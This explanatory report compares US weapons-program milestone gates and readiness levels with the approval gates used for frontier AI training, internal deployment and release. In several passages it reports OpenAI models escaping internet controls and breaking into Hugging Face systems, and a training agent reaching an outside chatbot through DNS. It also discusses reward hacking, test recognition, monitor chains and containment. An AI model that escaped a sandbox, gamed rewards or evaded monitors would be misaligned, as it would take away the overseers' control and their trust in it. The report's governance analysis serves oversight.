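# Designing Staged Approval Gates for Frontier AI Development and Deployment

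## Approval gates in weapons programs and in AI development

A staged approval gate is a point where a project must stop until a named authority has reviewed specified evidence and approved the next stage. Organizations use gates where each stage costs more than the last or where mistakes are hard to undo. For example, a drug company needs permission before testing a new drug on people and again before selling it. US weapons programs have used such gates for decades, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, has documented the results of many of those programs. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have more recently set up their own gates, and some legislators want governments to add others.

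Gates go by many names and vary a good deal in rigor, but five parts are enough to describe any of them:

- the trigger, meaning the event that brings a project to the gate, such as a plan to sign a development contract
- the evidence that the project team has to put forward, such as test results and cost estimates
- the decider, who has the power to say yes or no
- the possible outcomes, which are to pass, to pass with conditions, to hold until the team supplies what is missing, or to stop
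- the rule for reopening the decision if the facts behind it change.

A review is only a briefing if the decision-maker has no power to reject what is being reviewed. An approval that nobody can reopen also continues to apply even though the product may have changed substantially since it was granted, which matters a great deal for software.

### A weapons program from Milestone A to full-rate production

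The Defense Department, which runs these programs, now also calls itself the Department of War. President Trump made that name a secondary title by executive order in September 2025 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War*, 2025). The House of Representatives has since voted to write the name into law (PBS, *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming*), but only Congress as a whole can make the change official.

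The Department of Defense's instruction *Major Capability Acquisition* (2020) sets three main gates for a traditional program, Milestones A, B and C, and a later decision on full-rate production. Some programs skip most of this process by taking a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition. At every gate one official, the milestone decision authority, is the "sole and final decision authority". Boards and staff advise, and a signed memorandum records the decision. For some of the largest programs the authority is the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment; for others it is the acquisition chief of the military service that wants the weapon. The department's policy is to push decisions down to the lowest authorized level so that the people who know a program best make them, though those people may also have the most invested in it. The defense law for fiscal 2026 is also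 changing who decides by putting program management under portfolio acquisition executives, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary*.

A program reaches Milestone A after analysts have compared ways of meeting a military need. The authority then decides whether to spend money on maturing the technology. The program manager presents a strategy, a list of the technologies that need work, the main risks and a plan for reducing them. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* lists two questions that cost analysts help the authority answer: whether the department has budgeted enough for the program in its multiyear spending plan, and whether the program is an affordable way to meet the need. Commitments are still fairly light. In the next phase, several companies normally build competing prototypes, so the department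 can drop one design and keep another. At Milestone A, the authority also sets the criteria for leaving that phase and entering the one after it.

Milestone B starts full development, which the instruction calls engineering and manufacturing development. The program must show that it has adequately reduced every source of risk, from immature technology to manufacturing and cost. The authority then approves a baseline, a formal statement of the weapon's planned cost, schedule and performance. The law, reproduced in an unofficial copy in FedLexGraph's *Major Systems and Major Defense Acquisition Programs Generally*, bars the department from committing money to a program in development without an approved baseline unless the Under Secretary specifically allows it. The official who approves Milestone B also sets the size of the first, low-rate production run. If it exceeds 10 percent of the planned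 total, the Secretary of Defense must give Congress reasons. The approval to develop a weapon therefore includes a preliminary decision about producing it, made before the detailed design is finished.

Much of the decision may be made before Milestone B, when the authority approves the release of the request for proposals, the document that invites companies to bid for the development work. The Department of Defense allows a program to satisfy the Milestone B requirements at that point, and the later review then covers whatever has changed since. Both dates therefore matter for identifying where a program could have been stopped.

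Milestone C is the decision to begin production. The authority looks mainly at developmental testing, which engineers carry out, and at whether the design is stable, the software mature and the manufacturing risk tolerable. The department sets the criteria for this gate in advance, in the Milestone B memorandum. Approval permits low-rate production of enough units to get the production line going and to supply operational testing, in which typical users try the weapon in realistic conditions. For major programs, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must then report on whether the weapon is effective, suitable and survivable before the authority can move beyond low-rate production. The authority weighs the operational test results and the state of the manufacturing process at the full-rate production decision, after which the department can buy in quantity.

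Evidence improves from gate to gate, but acting on it becomes more expensive. A weapons program has studies and plans at Milestone A, but by full-rate production it has factories, suppliers, trained crews and years of budgets behind it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) describes two expensive late decisions. In late 2025, the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years of development and more than $7 billion. In November 2025, the Secretary of the Navy cut the Constellation class of frigates from 20 ships to two, after years of unstable design. Navy officials then told GAO that they planned to use $2 billion to find other work for the shipbuilder and to train and keep its workforce.

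### What the law asks of the decider

The U.S. Code sets out the five parts for Milestone B. The trigger is entry into full development, and the decider is the milestone decision authority. The evidence is a list of about fifteen factors, including a preliminary design review, a demonstration of the technology in a relevant environment, and cost and schedule estimates that the department's own cost assessment office agrees with. The authority must sign a written record and send it to the defense committees of Congress within 15 days. Under the reopening rule, a program manager must immediately report any change that alters the basis of the decision, and the authority may then rescind the approval.

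The rules are least detailed on the possible outcomes of a review. The statute provides for approval and rescission, and the department's instruction describes what an approval permits at each milestone. These passages do not specify when an authority should hold a program, pass it with conditions or stop it, which leaves a lot to one official's judgment and nerve.

Congress also loosened the test in December 2024. Until then, the authority had to certify that a program met the Milestone B requirements and could not delegate the job. If the authority waived a requirement, the department's budget documents had to flag the program prominently. Congress removed these rules, and the authority now confirms that he or she *considered* the factors. Under a literal reading, an official could find that the technology had not worked in a relevant environment and approve the program anyway. The official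 must still ensure that the information is "sufficient to warrant entry" into development, so there are grounds for refusing, but few findings would compel a refusal. The change may have a benefit, because a frank record of a risk that someone chose to accept may be more useful than a certificate that nobody fully believes. However, it is now harder to tell from the record alone whether the evidence affected the decision. Congress made the same change for Milestone A in the U.S. Code.

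### GAO's role and method

GAO works for Congress and has no part in approving programs. It can publish findings, make recommendations and testify, but only the department, the president or Congress, which controls the funding, can stop a program.

The law requires GAO to review the costliest weapons programs every year. Its 24th assessment, published in 2026, covers 104 programs with a planned cost of more than $2.4 trillion: 75 major programs, 23 on the middle tier and six that have yet to start on either route. The auditors sent 72 of the programs a questionnaire about schedules, development practices, software and cybersecurity, after testing the new questions. They checked the answers against documents such as budget submissions, decision memorandums, risk assessments and independent cost estimates, and also interviewed program officials. The work ran from April 2025 to July 2026. GAO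 generally uses "development start" for what the department calls Milestone B, and "production decision" for Milestone C.

This is a better record than almost any other field has of its own gates, but it has gaps. Much of the information comes from the program offices under review. GAO leaves out classified programs and the Missile Defense Agency's main system, which has no long-term baseline. The auditors had to use December 2023 reports for some cost figures because the department had issued no comprehensive set for the following year.

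The department usually agrees with GAO's recommendations but is slower to act on them. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) contained four recommendations on how decision authorities should review future programs. The department accepted all four, and GAO lists one as implemented and three as open. The department expects to revise the relevant part of its milestone instruction by the end of 2027.

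### How developers make a frontier model

In an early published proposal for AI gates, *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) divided the work into acquiring hardware, training the model and deploying it, and suggested that a government could require a license at each stage. That division still holds, but training and deployment now each have several stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer uses thousands of specialized chips to run an enormous body of text and other data through a network whose internal values start out random. The network repeatedly predicts what comes next, and the training software adjusts the values to improve the predictions. A gate could be placed just before this run, when the developer is about to commit the computing power. The decision-maker would have to rely on the results of earlier models and forecasts from them, because there would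 be no new model to test yet. An official at Milestone A is in roughly the same position.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks such as writing software or solving math problems, and the training software rewards success. Much of a model's skill at long, independent work comes from this stage. A model can also learn to earn the reward without doing the task as its developers intended, and it may be using real software tools while it learns. A gate could come before a large reinforcement learning run, with further checks at set points during it.

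Most of the evidence comes from evaluation. Testers measure what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as helping to build weapons, and how it behaves when it has the chance to deceive or to exceed its instructions. Developers can test partly trained versions at any time, although diagrams tend to show evaluation as a step between training and release. Smith wanted licenses to require evaluation at regular intervals during training, before deployment, and continuously afterwards.

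Companies often deploy a model internally before any customer sees it. Staff use it to write code, run experiments and sometimes help build its successor, and it may have broad access to the company's systems. Outsiders may not know it exists. A gate for internal deployment would come before the model gets that access, possibly weeks or months before the public announcement.

A developer can release a model externally in stages, from a few trusted testers to paying customers to everyone, and each expansion of access could require approval. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can withdraw the model later. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, anyone can download and modify them, and the developer can't recall those copies even if the approval decision is reopened.

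After release, the developer may train the model further, connect it to new tools or let it work longer on each problem. Any of these changes can make the model more capable than the version the decider approved. Milestone B rules require the program manager to report changes to a weapons program after approval. An AI gate would need its own definition of a change large enough to report.

### How far the comparison goes

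Some features of weapons programs have no close match in AI. Once a model exists, another copy costs very little, so there is no large production bill to hold back at a Milestone C. The heaviest spending comes early, on chips and training. The danger also comes early, because a model may be usable, and worth stealing, before its developer has finished testing it, whereas an unfinished missile design poses little threat. Smith gives the example of a rival country stealing a newly trained model from a poorly secured computing cluster, which a check at release would come too late to prevent.

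Ships and satellites are probably the closest parallel in the weapons rules. They cost too much for the Department of Defense to build one only for testing, so the first one built is tested and then enters service. The department allows such programs to combine Milestones B and C and to add later decision points. A frontier model is similar because testers examine more or less the same model that customers get. A limited release serves some of the same purpose as low-rate production by putting a small amount of the product into real use before the larger commitment.

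Weapons programs also move more slowly than AI development. The 43 major programs in GAO's 2026 assessment that had reached an initial usable capability took an average of 11 years to get there, while an AI company may release several models in one year. Weapons gates exist mainly to keep the government from buying something that is late, unaffordable or ineffective, whereas the AI gates discussed here are meant to protect people from harm. The defense record is therefore good evidence about how institutions judge readiness under pressure to proceed, but weaker evidence about whether a gate can prevent a catastrophe.

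### The question

Approval gates for frontier AI might catch problems, or they might become paperwork. A gate is only paperwork if the team would have gone ahead on the same day with the same product without it. It changes decisions if it leads the team to fix a fault, delay a run, narrow a release or give up the project. This includes faults the team fixes before the review because it expects a refusal.

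Outsiders can't easily tell an effective gate from a rubber stamp. Both produce a file of evidence and a signed approval, and a long run of passes could mean careful preparation or a decider who never says no. Better signs of an effective gate are conditions that were later enforced, dates changed because of a finding, and withdrawn approvals. GAO counts only one recommendation from 2025 as implemented. That July, the Air Force added a slide to its template for reviewing future programs, so that officials would assess each program's plans for good development practice. GAO expects the new guidance to help leaders step in early enough to influence a program, but that will depend on how they respond when the slide shows a bad plan.

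## The approval gates frontier AI models pass through now

As of December 2026, the company that builds a frontier model runs most of the gates the model must pass. Its staff assemble the evidence and its executives decide, while governments mainly receive documents or early access. OpenAI published several accounts of its gates between May and November 2026. The later ones came after a July incident in which OpenAI models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These accounts make OpenAI's process the best starting point for a comparison with other companies' rules and with the law.

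### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the basic rules and covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and speeding up AI research itself. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reads the test results and judges how dangerous a model is and how much risk its safeguards leave. It may then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards too weak and propose stronger ones or different conditions for the release. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair and can decide without its participation, and the framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", or hold up a decision.

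Leadership here means the chief executive or a designee, who makes all final decisions under the framework, including whether to deploy a model and which remaining risks to accept. OpenAI's chief executive is also responsible for the company's products and revenue. A milestone decision authority at the Pentagon likewise decides alone, but doesn't run the contractor.

The Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, oversees these decisions. It can review them and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, that can halt the release of systems it finds unsafe. According to OpenAI, the committee has reviewed launch evidence since at least the o1 model, including the company's criteria and evaluation results for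 that model. State attorneys general also secured commitments from OpenAI about safety and security decisions when the company restructured. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) calls such decisions the narrow domain in which total nonprofit control survived. The states can hold OpenAI to these commitments, but no attorney general has to approve a model.

In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and moved its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database. Different people now prepare the evidence for the advisory group. Their reports may get worse if no single team is responsible for them, though the change could also bring the work closer to the people who train the models.

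### Reinforcement learning runs

The 2025 framework is mainly about deployment. It lets OpenAI choose a checkpoint during development if the company expects severe risks before release, but it doesn't require a review of every large training run. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed a much earlier gate. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to set out the safety evidence in a structured document before they continue a frontier run. Ideally this document would be a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

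The trigger is the start or continuation of a frontier reinforcement learning run. The evidence has to cover three layers of protection, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- Alignment training, which should make the model behave as its developers intend. People and automated tools check the training data and tune the graders that hand out rewards. AI agents look for and repair faulty practice tasks that a model could score well on by cheating. The team also watches for signs that the model has recognized a test and changed its behavior.
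- Containment, which limits what the model can reach. The team hardens the sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and the infrastructure beneath it, and keeps attacking both to find holes. It also stores tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use.
- Monitoring, which should miss few known kinds of misbehavior. Priority alerts come with a deadline for a response.

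Someone other than the authors then looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond to it. The file goes to senior reviewers, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. On paper this is stricter than Milestone B, where one official's approval is enough.

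OpenAI also plans to make the senior leader in charge of a run directly responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and to count this in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee can see the safety case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is sound. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause all affected runs.

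It is still unclear how binding the guidelines and vetoes are. OpenAI calls the guidelines early best practices and was still introducing them when it published them. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, recounts that the company has dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who co-led its safety-case program, so it is introducing the guidelines without her. The vetoes may also conflict with the 2025 framework, which would seem to favor the chief executive if the chief scientist vetoed a run that the chief executive wanted to continue.

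### Stopping a run that has already started

A training run can continue long after a reviewer approves it, so OpenAI's rules for interrupting a run matter about as much as the initial decision. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the August post in which OpenAI disclosed a two-week training pause, describes a chain of monitors. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the system adds about 20 percent to the compute used by the activity it monitors. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

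The September guidelines go further by requiring the run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

An incident on September 20 suggests how these rules might work. An agent practicing a search task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through the training environment's DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses. Monitors caught this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). That is well over the 30 minutes in the August rule, if the alert was serious enough for the rule to apply. The automatic pause might not have helped either, because it is meant for alerts that nobody answers, and here someone answered but the agent kept going. OpenAI later halted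 training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks at two independent layers.

OpenAI has also built a central control system, the Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to write a stop function. If the Control Room fails, the output of frontier research models stops too. This solves the technical part of the problem, but in September people seem to have spent most of the two and a half hours deciding what to do.

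### Internal deployment

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides the company's handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 explains that a model must pass a safety review, which assesses both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

OpenAI isolates its research models and keeps frontier training off the internet. It gives several reasons for this. Research models haven't yet had all the safety training and reviews they need for release. Researchers may also use them in larger setups than customers do, such as 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. And during training, a model takes a huge number of actions that no person reviews individually.

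The internal deployment gate applies when a model moves from isolation to everyday use by staff. In the employee version of ChatGPT, for example, a model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before allowing such use, it tests the model's alignment and its monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can spot bad behavior. A model that writes out a plan to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that cheats without doing so. Some tests check for particular failures, such as slipping past a security restriction. Others replay past work from Codex, the company's coding tool, to see how the new model tends to behave. OpenAI also installs the same filters it uses for the public, which are meant to block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

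It is harder to tell who decides at this gate. The Safety Advisory Group may, but need not, check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. The 2025 framework covers agents that OpenAI deploys only internally if they substantially extend what AI can do, and the advisory group determines whether a system qualifies in unclear cases. For those systems, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

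Internal deployment resembles operational testing in that ordinary users try the product on real work and OpenAI uses the results when it decides on release. But much of the danger arises during the trial itself, because a model that misbehaves already has access to the company's code and possibly to the systems that monitor it. OpenAI therefore monitors all internal use of frontier models at this stage, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company. Staff who use Codex generally have to run it with a feature that checks risky actions and refers them back to the user.

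### External release

OpenAI's rules are most detailed for release to customers. The company reviews any frontier model it plans to release and any significant change to an existing release, such as publishing the weights. The team first runs automated evaluations and gives the advisory group a capabilities report. If the group wants more evidence, it can ask for a deeper investigation by human experts or outside testers. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the team also writes a safeguards report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each, how well those protections work and how much risk remains.

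The November account adds automated attacks on the finished model, a public summary of the results called a system card, and third-party testing for the most capable models. The commitment to third-party testing is firmer than in the 2025 framework, which promised it only where OpenAI thought it was warranted and a tester was available. Outside testers add evidence but have no vote on the release. Staff also review the alerts from internal deployment again to see whether the underlying model's behavior has changed.

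A developer can limit a release to certain users. OpenAI offers some of its models' stronger abilities only to defenders and researchers it has vetted, through a cyber defense program called Daybreak and a life sciences program called Rosalind. A developer can also decide not to release a model. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests.

OpenAI's rules for reopening an approval are looser than its rules for granting one. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working, it must check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient, but its framework doesn't suspend the approval in the meantime. OpenAI may also relax a safeguard after confirming that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully raise the overall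 risk, acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. A rival's release could therefore allow a model to pass a gate it would have failed earlier.

OpenAI also writes the conditions for its own most serious gate. Its 2025 framework reserves the top danger level, Critical, for abilities that could create new kinds of severe harm. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI is supposed to halt development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported on September 1, 2026, that Astra was the company's first Critical model, because of its skill at cyberattacks, and that it would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI decided what those safeguards had to be and could end the halt by specifying them, and nobody outside the company had to agree.

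### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that three developers' policies had much the same structure. Each policy set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were inadequate, and the policies typically called for evaluation during training, before release and after release. The companies also said they intended to explore oversight by third parties or boards.

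The gates differ mainly in who decides. Under Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in 2025, staff write a response plan when a test result reaches an "alert threshold", an early warning that a model may be getting close to a dangerous ability. A corporate body then reviews and approves the plan. This gives DeepMind's committees a power that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group lacks. However, the framework names three councils as examples and doesn't specify which one must act, so it would be hard to show afterwards that the wrong body had approved a plan, or that none had.

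The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy puts more weight on the company's argument for safety. Once a model is capable enough, Anthropic must make an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level. This is close to the safety case that OpenAI asked for more than a year later. High-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors and has no financial stake in the company. The Trust is about as close to an outside reviewer as any of the three companies has, but it is part of Anthropic's governance, and having to escalate a case to it is a weaker requirement than needing its approval.

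### The US executive order and the testing framework

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the federal government could examine top models up to 30 days before release. Officials finalized the framework in August. A participating developer's planned release triggers the review, and the main evidence is the model itself. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so developers don't need government approval to release a model.

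The administration hasn't published the framework, so outsiders don't know what the testers look for, what counts as a bad result or what happens after one. The administration let larger AI companies preview it, and The Information reported in November that officials were refusing to release information about it. For Milestone B, by contrast, anyone can read the list of factors that the decision authority must consider, even if the record of a particular decision stays inside the government. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that reason hardly applies to the name of the deciding official or the list of possible outcomes. Smaller developers that haven't seen the framework also can't prepare for it as larger ones can.

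Although no license is required, the government can evidently stop a model. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the overall result a licensing system in practice. But the export control law was written for another purpose, and the department acted without the agreed evidence and criteria that a full approval gate would have.

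OpenAI has proposed federal rules that include assessments by outside organizations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that this would require creating a private assessment industry from scratch. With only about five frontier developers to cover, government assessments could be faster and more independent. The paper also finds that the proposal covers legal liability for severe harm only as a single undeveloped principle, even though liability would give the other duties their force.

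### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law just over a year ago. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law therefore sets the trigger and the evidence, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. State officials don't review a model before its release, and they can seek penalties only after a company has broken the rules. The law's effect depends largely on how the state applies it, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

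OpenAI explains how it complies in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which also covers its European duties. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The governance framework has a much lower threshold for serious risk. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a disaster that killed 500 people would fall under only the governance framework.

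Under the governance framework, OpenAI decides what level of remaining risk is acceptable and won't deploy a model above that level unless it adds enough protection. It must also record why it accepted the risk and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This is a useful rule for reopening decisions because OpenAI has to list the conditions before anyone has a reason to argue that a particular change doesn't matter.

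### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives them a way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. A developer that signs writes a safety and security framework, then sends the European Commission's AI Office a model report with its risk assessment and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The developer doesn't have to wait for approval before releasing the model.

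The European rules are stronger on later review. As OpenAI describes its obligations, it must update a model report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. Further training, a riskier use of the model or a serious incident could all have that effect. The company also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update in some cases, such as when it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. OpenAI releases several models a year, so that exception could apply fairly often.

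The AI Act also allows the Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after its release. This is the clearest public power to stop a model in any of the rules described here, but officials would be using it on a product that people had already started to rely on.

### The gates side by side

None of these published rules requires a company to get outside approval before it trains, uses or releases a model. The table uses the 2025 versions of the Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies.

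| Stage | Gate | Evidence | Decider | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning run | OpenAI's training guidelines | Safety case, dissent report and the team's response | Senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist | Each reviewer has a veto; unanswered priority alerts pause the run |
| Internal deployment | OpenAI's safety review | Tests of alignment and monitorability; filters against misuse | Chief executive or delegate for major new agents; otherwise not clearly specified | Company leadership; the board can reverse a decision |
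| External release | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Capabilities report, safeguards report, some third-party testing | Chief executive or delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Company leadership; the board's safety committee can halt a release |
| Model reaches an alert threshold | Google DeepMind's framework | Response plan | One or more internal councils | The council can withhold approval of the plan |
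| Model reaches a high capability level | Anthropic's policy | Affirmative case that the risks are acceptable | The company, with high-risk cases going to the board and the Trust | Company leadership and board |
| Up to 30 days before US release | Voluntary federal framework | Access to the model | No government approver | None under the order; export controls are a separate power |
| Deployment under California law | SB 53 | Published framework and transparency report | The developer | None in advance; penalties for violations |
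| Release in the EU | AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety framework and model report | The developer | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release |

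## Readiness levels and capability thresholds

Whoever makes the decision at a gate has to compare the evidence with some standard. The Pentagon's main standard for the technology inside a weapon is the technology readiness level (TRL), a number from 1 to 9 that shows how far engineers have demonstrated a technology. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Both reduce many test results to a short label. GAO's reports on weapons show several ways such a label can mislead people who rely on it, and most of these problems could affect AI gates too.

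### The nine levels

NASA researchers devised a readiness scale in the 1970s, and the agency later extended it from seven levels to nine. GAO's *Is Your Project’s Technology Up to the Job?* (2016) credits NASA, the Department of Defense and others with the idea of formally assessing whether a technology has overcome its early problems. The version below follows the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, which draws on GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020).

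| Level | What people have shown so far |
|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | They have worked out a concept or a possible use |
| 3 | They have a proof of concept for the critical function |
| 4 | A component works in the laboratory |
| 5 | The technology works at laboratory scale |
| 6 | A pilot-scale prototype works in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A full-scale prototype works in a relevant environment |
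| 8 | The completed system has passed its tests |
| 9 | The system works in real operations |

Organizations define the levels differently, and GAO reprints several of the definitions in an appendix to its guide. In the Pentagon's version, a prototype reaches level 7 only in an operational environment, meaning the conditions in which troops would use it. In the table above, a relevant environment is enough, and that can be a good imitation of those conditions, so two engineers can use "level 7" to mean different tests.

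In 1999 GAO urged the Pentagon to adopt NASA's technology readiness scale and to delay full development of a weapon until its key technologies had reached a high level. The Pentagon endorsed the scale for major programs two years later. The scale is useful at a gate because each level corresponds to a demonstration. A manager who thinks a technology is nearly ready has to show what engineers built, how close it was to the final size and where they tested it.

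### How an assessment works

GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* divides the work into five steps:

1. The organization plans the assessment and picks a team, preferably engineers who know the field but don't work for the program.
2. The team identifies the critical technologies. It goes through a breakdown of the whole system and asks whether the weapon needs each part to meet its requirements, and whether the part is new or has a new use. A proven engine would normally stay off the list, but it belongs there if the designers plan to run it much hotter than before.
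3. The team rates each critical technology against the evidence. Take the seeker in the nose of a missile, which finds the target. If it has only tracked targets from a laboratory bench, it is at level 4 or 5 however good the results, because nobody has shown that it can survive the heat and vibration of flight.
4. The team writes a report. Program managers and outside reviewers check the facts and can object to the ratings.
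5. Managers and deciders use the findings. They can delay the program, switch to an older technology, or write a plan for maturing the weak ones, with tests, dates and costs.

According to a passage of the guide quoted by ArgonDigital, an automation company, GAO advises against relying on contractors' own assessments of their technology's readiness because their managers can be too optimistic, especially before they have won the contract. Managers may also knowingly accept an immature technology because they need the promised performance to win funding and support. Asking contractors would be quicker, but the answers may be unreliable for these reasons.

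### Level 6 or level 7

At Milestone B, a decision authority must consider whether the technology has been demonstrated in a relevant environment, which corresponds to level 6. GAO generally wants level 7. For the missile seeker, level 6 might mean a prototype on a rig that reproduces the heat and vibration of flight, and level 7 a near-final seeker guiding a missile towards a real target. In practice, the two standards differ by more than one level, because the authority now only has to consider the level 6 evidence.

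Level 7 seems the better rule for any technology that a program can't do without. If the technology fails the test after Milestone B, the program has to repair it while paying a full development team. There is still a reasonable case for the lower standard, because a level 7 test needs something close to a finished prototype, which can take years to build and is part of what a development contract pays for. GAO has made an exception for satellites in past annual reviews, accepting level 6 because testing anything in space first is so hard.

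Organizations can agree on a readiness scale and still disagree about how much readiness is enough. GAO criticized the Pentagon over two programs, Space Radar and the Transformational Satellite Communications System, a planned network of military satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Immature Technologies Cause Concern, Again* reports that GAO still considered both programs' readiness levels insufficient after a June 2007 update from the department. The auditors liked the Air Force's new plan to build the satellites in blocks but worried that funding pressures would override it. They recommended that the Air Force look for gaps between requirements and resources before approving product development.

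The department agreed with that recommendation, but there was still disagreement about whether the programs had done enough. A department can accept general advice about gaps without conceding that a particular program isn't ready. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled the satellite network in 2009.

A low rating doesn't stop a program either unless someone acts on it. The Army's Future Combat Systems, a program of new weapons and IT systems, was halfway through its schedule when 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature, according to Nextgov's *GAO Guide Helps Agencies Tell When Emerging Tech is Primetime Ready* (2016). The department scrapped the program after five years and $12 billion.

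### What the ratings leave out

An assessment team can't rate a technology that isn't on its list. The Army is developing the XM30, an infantry combat vehicle, to replace the Bradley. GAO found in July 2026 that the Army had identified 16 critical technologies for it only within the past year, when the program also completed its critical design review. Two of them, the high-voltage batteries and a starter motor generator, are immature. Before the list existed, a reviewer counting immature technologies would have found none. GAO says late identification makes a program more likely to carry immature technology into the next phase and have to redesign something.

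Sometimes a program has a better reason for adding critical technologies to its list late. The Army's Mid-Range Capability, which fires existing Navy missiles from land, delivered its first battery in September 2023. Its managers have since identified three more critical technologies, all immature. Two of them, wireless communications and a smaller operations center, came from feedback from military commands. The original list was presumably complete until the design changed. AI developers face the same problem more often, because they can connect an approved model to new tools in an afternoon.

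Parts that work separately may fail to work together. The Navy's E-130J, an aircraft for relaying orders to nuclear missile submarines, combines an existing transport plane with new and existing communications equipment. Some of the existing equipment might well have earned a readiness level of 9 on its old aircraft. An independent assessment in September 2024 warned that fitting everything together would be complex, but the Navy awarded the development contract that December. The decision to begin low-rate production has since slipped by about a year, and contractors are now modifying existing systems to make them lighter.

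The Army's Precision Strike Missile had a milder version of the problem. Nine of its ten critical technologies are mature, yet failures in its first phase of operational testing helped delay the full-rate production decision by six months. Program officials say they have overcome the failures.

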